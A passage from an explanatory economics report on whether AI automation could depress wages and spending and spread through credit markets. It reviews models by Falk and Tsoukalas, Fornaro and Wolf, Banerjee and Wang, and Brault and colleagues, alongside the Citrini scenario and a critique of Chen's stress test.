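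The basic model holds wages fixed, but lower pay could lead firms to keep more workers. Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which the wage falls by half a percent for every percentage point of tasks automated. In the seven-firm case, firms then automate 44% of their tasks instead of 65%, still above the 26% that would be best for them jointly. This saves many jobs, but everyone still working takes a pay cut of about 22%, so workers' total income falls by 46%, almost exactly as much as with fixed wages.

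Total output is also fixed in the model, so it describes lost income and profit but not shortages. The industry makes as many goods as before because AI does each task as well as the worker did, and only the price falls. Suppose each of the seven firms has one unit of work and buyers other than the workers spend 10 in the industry. Before automation, workers buy 26% of the goods. Afterwards the price is 12% lower, but workers can afford only 16% of the goods, and the other buyers take the rest. If the industry sold food, the shops would stock as much as before, but the workers' families would buy 38% less.

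Better AI would increase output further but make firms' problem worse. A firm whose AI produces more per task can take customers from its rivals, so each firm automates more to avoid falling behind, and their gains cancel out. In the same example, if AI produced 10% more per task than a person, firms would automate 78% of tasks and the industry's output would rise by about 8%, but firms would earn 0.032 less per task than with no automation. Buyers who kept their incomes would benefit from the lower prices, so lower profit doesn't mean society as a whole is poorer.

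The model also has no central bank. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) add one to a similar account of falling demand and find that the bank can turn an AI slump into a boom by stimulating spending, though with complications.

One way to test the theory is to look for falling profits alongside mass layoffs. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so this combination would be hard to explain without something like the demand externality. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services. The US totals don't show this pattern, as corporate earnings were rising in 2026 and displacement was still limited. But rising profits don't rule out the externality, because firms in the seven-firm case also earn slightly more than before.

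### Keeping staff if others do

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm should automate regardless of what its rivals do. In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), a service firm's best choice depends on what other firms choose, as it might among law offices and design studios in one city. A firm that keeps its team of specialists offers a better service and earns more from each dollar of sales, but it has to pay their salaries even when business is slow. A firm that automates has a smaller payroll and pays an outside AI supplier for each job. A firm therefore does better to keep its team when the market is busy and to automate when it is quiet.

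Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales before paying $40 in salaries, while an automated firm keeps 40 cents before paying $20. Each firm makes $80 in sales to clients elsewhere, plus local sales equal to 70% of local wages.

| | Sales per firm | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other firms keep their teams | 108 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
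| All other firms automate | 94 | 16.4 | 17.6 |

The firm does best to do what the others do, whether that is keeping its team or automating. Either situation can last, though every firm earns 24.8 when all keep their teams and only 17.6 when all automate. The name refers to the "big push", an older theory in which factories become profitable when many open together, because each one's wages pay for the others' products. Here the process is reversed, and each firm's layoffs reduce the others' sales.

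The remedy depends on whether automating is always a firm's best choice. If it is, a government has to keep taxing automation for as long as displaced workers lose income. If firms are only stuck in the worse of two stable situations, temporary help may be enough. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, without public money, until the teams are back. Similarly, California requires carmakers that sell too few electric vehicles to buy credits from competitors.

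Within a certain range, the same city could recover or decline depending on whether firms expect demand to grow or shrink. If too few teams are left, rebuilding them can cost more than it is worth, so help would have to come early. Lower wages make the trap less likely but don't rule it out. Local ownership doesn't rule it out either, because the fees for AI still leave the city.

The model's result depends on the assumption that human teams earn more per dollar of sales than AI working alone. As AI improves, that advantage could shrink until firms automate regardless of demand, and Falk and Tsoukalas's result would then apply again. The model also describes a region, not a whole country. Money that leaves a city for an AI company is still spent or invested somewhere, so one city could slump while the national economy grew.

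### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can be too fast even if total spending never falls. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, trace the harm to displaced workers' inability to borrow. A worker whose occupation is automated earns less at first, then slowly moves to another and recovers part of the loss. She could keep up her spending in the meantime by borrowing against her later pay, but lenders are wary of people without steady work. Once her savings are gone, she has to cut back, and a dollar this year is then worth much more to her than a dollar in five years.

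When firms decide how fast to automate, they don't consider how much displaced workers need income now. They weigh present against future profits using the market interest rate, which suits people who can save and borrow freely. Delaying automation by a year costs the firm some profit, but it gives the worker another year of higher pay when she most needs it. Beraja and Zorzi show that a government should slow automation for this reason even if it doesn't care about inequality, unless it can get enough money directly to displaced workers.

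In a detailed version of the model fitted to US data, including wages in different occupations since 1980, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without a tax. The best policy stretches this to 22 years, with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. Society as a whole gains 0.20%. To help the displaced workers as much by topping up their wages, the government would have to give each of them about $20,000 on average, in present value.

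These gains are modest, and they come from a transition that lasts decades. Someone with a few weeks of savings has a better chance of getting through the transition if their job disappears late, when fewer others are looking for work. The estimates provide little information about an AI transition that takes two or three years, which would leave far more people looking for work at once.

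## Whether cheaper goods, investment and interest rates can replace lost spending

Many economists doubt that AI could cause a lasting collapse in spending, even if firms ignore the sales that their layoffs cost other firms. Each step of their argument holds only under certain conditions. They argue that every dollar of output is also someone's income, so if wages fall, profits rise, and the owners will spend or invest the money. Competition will turn lower costs into lower prices, so people's remaining income will buy more. If spending still falls short, the central bank can cut interest rates.

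### Where the saved wages go

Output and income are equal by definition, and statisticians' separate measurements of them roughly agree. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put US growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.4% measured by income and 4.3% measured by output.

But output and income are equal in a slump too. If a factory makes 100 fridges and sells 90, statisticians count the other ten as investment in inventory, so measured output still equals income. (Rising inventories were the main reason US growth picked up in the third quarter, according to the first estimate in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).) With ten fridges unsold, the factory then makes fewer and pays out less income. Where output and income settle depends on how much people choose to spend.

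Suppose 10% of national income moves from people who spend 90% of it to people who spend 40%. Consumption falls by

0.10 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.05

or 5% of national income, which in the United States would be about $1.65 trillion a year. Investment, net exports or government purchases would have to rise by that much to keep total spending level. Without such a rise, output would fall by more than 5%, because lower sales reduce incomes, which reduces sales again. The table shows this for an economy where workers at first earn 60 of every 100 and owners earn 40. "Other spending" is investment, net exports and government purchases.

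| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income | Consumption | Other spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 100 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| After, other spending unchanged | 85.7 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 55.7 | 30 |
| After, other spending fills the gap | 100 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| After, AI also raises output by 10% | 110 | 55 | 55 | 71.5 | 38.5 |

If other spending fills the gap, output doesn't fall, but workers still lose a sixth of their income. Output would have to grow by 20% for them to earn as much as before.

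### Whether owners' savings become investment

Money that owners save adds to demand only when someone spends it on newly produced goods or services. An owner who buys existing shares passes the money to the seller, who may spend it or save it. A company that sells bonds to build a warehouse creates demand, but companies build warehouses when they expect more sales, and falling wages give them little reason to expect that.

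AI has given firms another reason to invest. US business investment excluding housing grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). These are first estimates, and statisticians have since revised total investment upwards. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already grown by more than 65% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 9% at the other companies in the S&P 500. In *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, Lenzu (2026) attributes this spending overwhelmingly to expectations of future returns, since most of the productivity gains have yet to arrive.

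Much of the money spent on AI investment goes abroad. If a company buys $100 million of servers and $60 million of that pays for imported chips and parts, demand for American output rises by only $40 million. James Hamilton made this point on Econbrowser about the third-quarter figures, calling the net contribution of AI investment "more modest" than the headline. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that US imports grew at an annual rate of 19.7%, mostly because of computer chips and related products.

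AI investment may also displace other investment. Spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, according to Baker, and businesses in several regions report that they can't find construction workers. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes this to competition from data centres, while Wiseman and Baker put more weight on mortgage rates. A data centre adds less to total demand than it costs if builders are scarce, though it would add more if layoffs had left many of them idle.

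Investment also has to last as long as the shift in income. Lenzu cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment through 2028. Spread over three years, that is nearly $1 trillion a year worldwide, less than the $1.65 trillion gap in the American example alone. Once firms have built the data centres, they mainly need to replace what wears out. At the 15% annual rate that Fornaro and Wolf assume for capital in general, replacing $3 trillion of equipment would take $450 billion a year, while the workers would still be without their lost income.

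Exports could replace the lost spending in one country, but countries can't all export more than they import at the same time. Governments could replace it by buying more, if they had enough revenue or could borrow enough.

### Who gains when prices fall

Lower prices help people in proportion to what they still have to spend. In the example where workers' income falls from 60 to 50, prices would have to fall by about 17% to restore their purchasing power. If AI cut the price of a quarter of their purchases by 40%, their living costs would fall by only 10%. A household with no income or savings gains nothing from lower prices.

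Firms' costs may not fall quickly either. Lenzu treats the change in a firm's cost per unit as the change in what it pays for labour, materials and equipment, minus the change in its efficiency. AI can raise what firms pay, by making chips and specialists scarce, before it improves efficiency. Firms also have to retrain staff and reorganise work, which can make them less efficient at first. Lenzu adds that firms use AI disproportionately in marketing, customer support and sales, where it can raise profit without lowering production costs.

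The effect on prices also depends on the type of AI. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), distinguishes AI that makes workers more productive at their existing tasks (augmentation) from AI that takes over tasks (automation). In their model, augmentation lowers costs and prices, while automation raises both in the short run, even though each firm expects to save money. This happens because firms all try to replace workers at once and compete for a fixed stock of machines, which raises the cost of using them. The increase could disappear if suppliers expanded production fast enough. So far they haven't, and prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades, according to Baker.

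Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, supports the optimistic view. Before taking the job, he wrote that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". In October 2026 he still thought that rising productivity would let the economy grow faster without inflation, according to *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026). He may be right over a decade, but consumer prices were still rising in October, so cheaper goods were not yet compensating people for lost wages.

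### A slump or a boom from the same technology

Fornaro and Wolf show how the same advance in AI can lead to either a slump or a boom. In their model, workers spend all their wages. Capitalists, the richest tenth, own the machines and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger part of each extra dollar as they get richer. Wages in dollars adjust slowly. AI increases J, the share of tasks that machines do, which is also the share of income that goes to capitalists.

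Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) where it was. Workers' wages all come back to firms as sales, so total output depends on how much capitalists consume and firms invest. At a fixed interest rate, both of these depend only on the total income of capital, which is J times output. That total therefore ends up where it started:

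output after ÷ output before = J before ÷ J after

If J, the owners' share of output, rises from 0.40 to 0.43, output falls to 0.40/0.43, or 93% of its old level. Owners earn exactly as much as before because their larger share offsets the fall in output. Workers' income falls by 11.6% because both output and their share of it shrink. Firms could use more machines, but they expect weaker sales, and the two effects on investment cancel out.

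Suppose the central bank cuts interest rates as far as necessary to keep everyone who wants to work employed. Lower rates make saving less attractive to capitalists and borrowing cheaper for firms. Firms can count on customers, so they build the machines that the new technology needs. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, output eventually rises by 10%. Workers then receive 57% of 110 instead of 60% of 100, a gain of 4.5%. At first, however, workers' consumption drops because their share of income shrinks before the new machines exist.

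Fornaro and Wolf call their choice of numbers "highly speculative" and don't predict a slump. They note that if AI sped up scientific discovery, people might expect faster growth and spend more straight away. The slump in their model happens only if the central bank doesn't react for years, but central banks usually cut rates when unemployment rises. The argument that spending will recover therefore depends mainly on whether rate cuts would be large enough and whether inflation would be low enough to allow them.

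### Early inflation

In the model, inflation is the first obstacle. At full employment,

real wage = labour share × output per worker

If the labour share falls from 60% to 57%, a drop of one twentieth, output per worker has to rise by 5.3% to keep real wages level. If output per worker has risen by only 2% so far, because firms are still building, real wages have to fall by about 3% for firms to keep employing everyone. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through prices rising by about 3% while pay stays the same.

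If the central bank refuses to allow this inflation, it has to keep interest rates high, and employment falls. The country could then have fast productivity growth, high inflation and a weak job market at the same time. The problem is worst with AI that is just good enough to replace people but adds little to output. As firms install more machines, productivity catches up, and inflation in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation falls slightly below target.

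### How far interest rates can fall

The second obstacle is a later fall in the natural interest rate, the rate at which spending is just enough to keep everyone who wants work employed. This rate rises while firms are investing heavily. When the building boom ends, workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption, and the natural rate falls below where it began.

Central banks can't cut interest rates far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead. If the natural rate is lower than the lowest rate the central bank can set, spending stays too low and unemployment persists. Economists call this a liquidity trap. Falling prices make it worse, because if people expect prices to fall by 2% a year, an interest rate of zero is a real rate of 2%. Cheaper goods would then help consumers but make it harder for the central bank to reduce unemployment.

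In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the safe real interest rate is 0.5% before the economy enters the trap. For simplicity, they assume the real rate can't fall below zero. A central bank that people trusted to deliver 2% inflation could lower the real rate to about −2%, so it would have more room to cut than the model allows.

Interest rates would still start from an uncomfortably low level. *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), a post by Sophia Cho and John Williams on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, estimates that the US natural rate, after inflation, moved between 2.5% and 4% from 1970 to 2000 and has since fallen to about 1%. The labour share fell over the same period. Fornaro and Wolf's theory fits this pattern, but so do others. Cho and Williams suggest that slower growth and longer lives may have lowered both. They also use the natural rate to explain the labour share, while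 Fornaro and Wolf's explanation runs in the other direction.

Lenzu doubts that anyone can yet tell which way AI will move the natural rate of interest. If AI makes research itself faster, people will expect lasting growth, and the rate could stay higher. If AI raises output once and growth then returns to normal, the rate will rise and then fall back. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, and more income may go to rich households, which spend less of it. Both changes would push the rate down.

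### Paying part of the wage bill

Fornaro and Wolf propose that governments subsidise employment, or cut taxes on labour, alongside the central bank's efforts. In their model the government pays a fraction s of every firm's wage bill and taxes capitalists to fund it. Workers' share of income becomes

(1 − J) ÷ (1 − s)

With J at 0.43, a 5% subsidy brings the share back to 0.57/0.95, or 60%. The subsidy would cost 3% of output, the same share that automation had moved to owners. In an economy the size of the United States, that is about $1 trillion a year.

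A subsidy helps with both obstacles. It makes labour cheaper for firms without cutting workers' pay, so prices don't have to rise as much in the early phase. Later it gives money to people who spend it, so the central bank has less need for lower rates. At full employment, workers' extra spending forces the central bank to raise rates, which discourages investment, but in a slump the extra sales encourage investment. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. People without jobs receive nothing from it unless it leads a firm to hire them.

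### When AI affects only some industries

Even a central bank with plenty of room to cut interest rates may not be able to direct spending to where the job losses are. In the model by Brault and colleagues, AI changes only one of two sectors, which accounts for 30% of spending and jobs. Households always split their spending between the sectors in the same proportions, wages can't fall and, at first, workers can't switch sectors. For example, if accounting firms replaced staff with AI and the central bank cut rates, most of the extra spending would go to the other sector, say restaurants, which already employ everyone available. Restaurant prices would rise while some accountants were still out of work.

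The table shows how many percentage points the central bank must cut interest rates by to restore full employment. Augmentation raises the productivity of workers in the affected sector by 3%, and automation raises machines' share of the sector's tasks from 30% to 34%. At full employment, both add the same amount to the sector's output.

| | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1.48 | 3.34 |
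| Workers can move freely between sectors | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Machines can move freely between sectors | 1.06 | 4.09 |
| Prices adjust at once | 0 | 5.99 |

If AI makes workers more productive and prices adjust at once, sales rise enough to keep all of them employed, as in the argument from cheaper goods. If AI takes over their tasks instead, prices that adjust at once make unemployment worse, because costs go up. In both cases, helping workers change industry reduces the necessary interest rate cut by more than two thirds.

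The Federal Reserve's policy rate was between 3.75% and 4% in October 2026, so a cut of 3.34 percentage points would leave it close to zero. The AI shock in this model is small, and a larger one could require deeper cuts than the Fed could make. In the basic model, reducing unemployment by one point also adds about two points to inflation.

Brault and colleagues assume a single household that pools everyone's income, so moving money from workers to owners has no effect on spending in their model. The unemployment they model is in addition to the kind that Fornaro and Wolf describe. They also warn that low interest rates can delay adjustment by keeping people in a shrinking industry instead of moving to another, though workers can move only if employers elsewhere are hiring.

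### Which phase the US economy resembles

The US economy in late 2026 looks most like the early investment boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

| | Early boom in the model | United States, second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Rises strongly | Business investment up at a 12.7% annual rate |
| Inflation | Above target | 3.8% over the year to October; target 2% |
| Interest rates | Rise | Ten-year government bond yield up about 1 point in a year |
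| Labour share | Falls | Lowest on record |
| Consumption | Falls at first | Grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter on first estimates |
| Employment | Full | Unemployment changed little |

Private domestic demand, which excludes trade, inventories and government, grew at a 5.8% rate in the third quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, credits the upward revision partly to AI investment. The Fed worried more about too much spending than too little. Gioino (2026), in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*, reports that two of its twelve voting members wanted to raise rates in October and that traders were betting on a rise in December.

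The consumption data depart most from the model. Baker calculates that total wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the year, so he thinks richer households are spending stock market gains. That spending could fall if share prices fell. Consumer spending adjusted for inflation had already stalled in September, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, and Brown reports that it stalled again in October. In late November, Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cited estimates that growth in both output and private domestic demand would slow to 2.9% in the fourth quarter.

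Other causes could explain much of the same evidence. War with Iran has raised energy prices, and the labour share was already falling before generative AI. Baker also questions the common view that AI spending explains most of the rise in long-term interest rates, since investors may expect the Fed to keep its own rate higher. New York Fed president John Williams called it "extraordinarily difficult" to identify structural change as it happens, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Williams* (2026). Lenzu points to the late 1990s, when Fed chairman Alan Greenspan resisted calls to raise rates aggressively because he believed, correctly, that computers had raised productivity, but share prices still crashed.

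In the later phase, AI investment would level off, inflation would drop below target, and the Fed would have to keep cutting rates to prevent unemployment from rising. If wages instead caught up with output as the new equipment came into use, the optimists would have been right about spending.

### Households that a boom leaves out

Policy can raise a country's total pay and spending and still leave some people with no income. In the boom that Fornaro and Wolf describe, workers' total pay ends up 4.5% higher. It would rise by the same amount if 95 of every 100 workers earned 10% more and the other five earned nothing. Supermarkets would sell more food than before, but the five without pay would struggle to buy any.

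The models can't show this because neither includes someone who lives alone and has lost her only wage. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, all workers are identical and share any loss of work equally. In the model by Brault and colleagues, a single household automatically supports its unemployed members.

The early phase of a boom would be especially hard on a laid-off worker. Prices rise before most workers gain anything, and in the Bank of Canada model they rise in the industries AI hasn't affected, which could include some that sell necessities. The new jobs may be in another city or need skills she lacks. Lower interest rates raise the value of shares and houses, which she may not own. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, where each period is a year, workers' consumption takes time to recover. An average household with $5,000 in savings and no income runs out of money in about three weeks at its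 usual spending, or about six if it buys only essentials. Until she finds work, she depends on transfers, family or credit.

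## How lost salaries could spread through mortgages, lenders and asset prices

Credit can cover a household's expenses for a few months without wages, but loan payments don't shrink when the household's income does. Suppose a couple earns $150,000 a year and pays $30,000 of it on a mortgage and a car loan. If one of them takes a lower-paying job and their income drops by a third, to $100,000, what they have left after the loan payments drops by 42%, from $120,000 to $70,000. They then have to cut their other spending by that much, draw on savings or fall behind on the loans.

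If a couple lose their salaries and owe $400,000 on a house worth $500,000, they can still sell it and repay the lender. But if many of their neighbours sell in the same year and prices fall by 25%, the sale brings in only $375,000, and the couple or the lender loses the other $25,000.

Such losses reduce new lending. Suppose a bank has lent $100, using $90 of deposits and $10 of its owners' money (its capital). If it loses $2 on bad loans, it has $98 of loans and $8 of capital left. To keep capital at 10% of loans, it has to raise new capital or cut its loans by another $18, to $80. If it cuts lending, firms that relied on those loans invest less and employ fewer people, and some of the people who lose their jobs have mortgages too.

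### Debt deflation and the bank failures of 1930 to 1933

The American economist Irving Fisher described a spiral of this kind in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933). Borrowers with too much debt rush to sell assets to repay it. Repaying bank loans shrinks the money supply, because banks create deposits when they lend. Prices fall, which reduces firms' profits and net worth, so firms cut output and jobs. People then hoard cash, which slows spending further.

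Falling prices also make the remaining debts harder to repay. Fisher estimated that by March 1933 Americans had reduced their debts by about 20% in dollars, but each dollar had come to buy about 75% more goods. Measured in goods, their debt had changed to

0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40

times its original size. They owed 40% more after years of repaying. One objection is that a debtor's loss from falling prices is a creditor's gain. But debtors usually spend more of each dollar than creditors do, and a creditor gains nothing from a borrower who defaults.

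About 9,000 US banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, more than a third of those open in 1929. Depositors eventually lost about a fifth of the $6.8 billion they held in these banks. Depositors who feared that other banks would fail withdrew cash, so even sound banks had to sell bonds and call in loans. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz (1963) blamed the depth of the Depression mainly on the resulting fall of about a third in the money stock. Ben Bernanke (1983) argued that the failures also destroyed banks' knowledge of which borrowers were reliable, so even creditworthy firms and farmers struggled to borrow.

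US consumer prices are now rising, which makes fixed debts easier to repay for people whose pay keeps up. But if a worker's pay falls, their debt becomes harder to repay whatever happens to prices.

### Why professionals' spending matters so much

Suppose one US household in a hundred halves its spending. Based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025, total consumer spending falls by about 0.2% if these households are all in the poorest fifth, and by about 1% if they are all in the richest fifth. Losing the same number of jobs can therefore cost shops and restaurants several times as much when the jobs are well paid.

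The true figure could be higher, because estimates of the richest fifth's share of spending differ widely. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) gives a range of 47% to 65% and attributes the low end to surveys like the official one. But the official survey's figure for 2024 was 38.3%, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

| Estimate | Richest fifth's share of spending | Method |
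|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024 | 38.3% | Asks households what they spent |
| Dallas Fed, 2020–2025 | About 57% | Subtracts estimated saving from after-tax income |
| Moody's Analytics, third quarter of 2025 | 59% | Subtracts estimated saving from after-tax income |

Surveys probably miss some of what rich people spend, because people with the highest incomes are the most reluctant to answer. Horwich (2026) points out in *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?* that the official survey now captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because it leaves out items such as employer-paid health care. Moody's method can instead overstate spending, because it counts any income that it doesn't identify as saving as spending.

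Moody's estimates that the richest tenth of Americans account for 45.8% of spending, which looks high when compared with their income, a check proposed by the economist Antoine Levy. By most estimates they receive 30% to 37% of after-tax income, and they save a larger share of it than others do, so their share of spending should be lower still. Some of them may spend out of wealth, which would explain part of the gap. Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's estimates, trusts the rising trend more than the level, according to Advisor Perspectives. But the trend is also uncertain, because an experimental government series that combines survey data with the national accounts shows almost no change since 2000.

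Chen calculates that a 10% fall in the richest fifth's income would cut total consumption by 4.7% to 6.5%. This assumes that these households cut their spending by the full 10%, though many have savings to draw on. The estimate also covers the whole group, including surgeons, landlords and pensioners, not just people whose work AI might do. If households used savings to offset half the loss, and the group's share of total consumption were taken from the official survey, total consumption would fall by 1.9%.

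When well-paid households give up holidays and restaurant meals, some cooks and cleaners lose work. They have less non-essential spending to cut, so they could go short of food before the better-paid households do.

### The Citrini scenario

*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), an essay by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, describes how these links could produce a crash. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

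In the memo, layoffs at first raise profits and share prices. A firm that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its total costs have fallen even though its AI budget has quadrupled, so it can keep buying AI when sales are weak. Software companies lose revenue because they charge for each user. When their clients cut 15% of their staff, they also cancel 15% of their licences, and the software companies then replace their own workers.

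A laid-off product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 as an Uber driver. Many others also start driving, which pushes down drivers' pay. High earners live on savings for two or three quarters, so the damage doesn't appear in the data until their spending drops.

The losses then reach lenders. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend to firms outside the banking system. Life insurers have put customers' retirement savings into these loans, and regulators make the insurers hold more capital just as markets seize up. Finally, people with excellent credit records start missing mortgage payments because they have lost the salaries they borrowed against. House prices are down 11% in San Francisco, but missed payments nationally are still well below 2008 levels when the memo ends.

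Several companies' shares fell after the essay appeared. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's market dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. According to Daly in *The Convergence Problem*, Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles' *War of the Worlds* broadcast.

Many of the replies concern the missing money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities thought the scenario required wages to collapse and owners of capital to spend nothing. It requires less than that, because total spending can fall if owners merely spend less of the money than workers did. But the memo neglects what owners do with their profits. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*,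 adds that it ignores how much more people might buy once AI makes services cheaper. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* on Noahpinion, objects that without an explicit model, nobody can tell why the economy crashes. He thinks governments would know how to respond if it did.

Flight also doubts that AI would replace workers so quickly. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, and replacing office workers on this scale would take so much computing power that its price might rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. He notes that job adverts for software engineers in early 2026 were up 11% from a year earlier, though young programmers have fared worse than that suggests. Paul Kedrosky, a technology investor, was more sympathetic. He cited "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages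 stagnated, which would mean a long squeeze on workers rather than a sudden crash.

Some of the memo's dates have now passed, and its timetable looks too fast, though a slower version could still happen. In the memo, there are about 1.7 unemployed people per job opening in October 2026, but the actual ratio was close to one in June. The memo also describes ten-year government bond yields starting to fall around the end of 2026, but actual yields had risen by about a percentage point over the year.

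### Chen's stress test

Xupeng Chen, an engineer at New York University, built a model of much the same story in March 2026. Each year the labour share changes by

ρ − d·f − βπ

where ρ is the work that new tasks create, f is the pace at which AI takes over tasks and d is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms actually automate. The last term is the feedback. When sales fall short of what firms expected by a proportion π, they automate more, and β measures how strongly they react. Chen concludes that the labour share settles at a lower level if AI improves slowly, but spirals towards zero if AI improves faster than some threshold.

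The printed proof doesn't support this conclusion. It rests on an eigenvalue, a number that is negative if small disturbances die away and positive if they grow:

λ = −(d·f′ − ρ′ + βc)

Here f′ and ρ′ measure how strongly automation and new tasks respond to AI's progress, and c is the share of wages that workers spend. With Chen's values (d = 0.80, f′ = 0.15, β = 0.30, c = 0.85 and a negligible ρ′), λ is about −0.37, so any disturbance shrinks by half in just under two years. Doubling f′ changes λ to about −0.49 and shortens that time to 1.4 years. Faster displacement therefore makes the economy in the model more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes. A stronger reaction from firms (a higher β) also makes it more stable, though this reaction is supposed to drive the spiral.

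Chen's formula for the threshold doesn't follow from this eigenvalue either. With the same values, the formula gives a threshold of about 44% a year without new tasks, and a higher one with them. Yet Chen calls the "extreme" scenario explosive, even though AI improves by only 40% a year in it.

A spiral remains possible in Chen's basic equation if firms keep expecting their old level of sales. Each fall in the labour share then widens the shortfall in sales and leads to more automation, however slowly AI improves. If firms lower their expectations, the shortfall disappears and the feedback stops. The outcome depends on how quickly they adjust, which the proof doesn't cover.

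In Chen's separate simulations, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over a decade if AI improves by 20% a year and governments do nothing. When Chen varied all the assumptions together in 2,000 runs, the median run was benign and about 14% produced a demand shortfall of more than 30%. The 14% depends on the ranges Chen chose for those assumptions, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. The model also assumes owners spend only 15% of their income, although Chen cites estimates of 30% to 40%.

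#### Falling money velocity

Chen argues that money will circulate more slowly as income moves from workers to owners. The velocity of money is the value of a year's output divided by the amount of money. In the United States it fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025, a drop of 36%. But under Chen's formula, a fall in workers' share of income from 65% to 56% accounts for only about 10%, and their share probably fell by less than that over those years. Most of the drop in velocity must have other causes, such as the large amounts of money the Federal Reserve created after 2008 and in 2020.

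#### Mortgages and private credit

Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes. Chen estimates how a permanent pay cut would affect a good borrower's chance of default, using the example of someone whose income starts at 1.5 times their debt payments. The second column below uses that example. The third applies the same formula to someone whose debt payments take 43% of income, long a common upper limit for US mortgage lenders.

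| Permanent loss of income | Default risk, debt payments 67% of income | Default risk, debt payments 43% of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | Almost zero |
| 20% | 18.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 40.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 22.5% |

If a borrower's income is 1.5 times their debt payments, two thirds of it goes to lenders, which is a very high share for a good borrower. This ratio would be more realistic if "income" meant what is left after tax and food. In both columns, the risk rises slowly at first and then steeply as pay falls, so a few people losing most of their pay would do more damage than many people losing a little. Chen acknowledges that a national mortgage crisis would also require lasting losses that hit many borrowers together and leave them unable to renegotiate.

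Chen puts private credit at $2.5 trillion worldwide. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, estimates $1.5 to $2 trillion, according to Second Order Dynamics. The economist Jared Bernstein, in his newsletter econjared, compares $1.7 trillion of private credit with the $2.8 trillion of subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers) before the 2008 crisis, when the economy was much smaller.

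Investors can't pull their money out of private credit overnight the way bank depositors did in 1930. Even the more flexible funds let them redeem only 5% of shares each quarter, and US banks had committed only about $95 billion to private credit funds at the end of 2024, according to Chicago Booth. Funds with heavy losses would more likely stop making new loans, which would hurt the companies that depend on them. Insurers are harder to judge, but Chen reports that US life insurers held $600 to $800 billion of private credit and similar assets in 2024, concentrated in a few firms.

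### Recessions and a fall in AI share prices

A recession that AI didn't cause could still speed up displacement. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that jobs threatened by earlier waves of automation saw 88% of the decline in their share of employment between 1990 and 2017 come during recessions or in the months just before or after, according to NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026). A likely reason is that firms lose fewer sales by reorganising work when business is slow. Timing alone doesn't prove that machines replaced these workers, since recessions also hit manufacturing hard. But Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) found that employers raised skill requirements in job adverts more in US cities that the 2007–2009 recession hit harder, and kept them higher afterwards.

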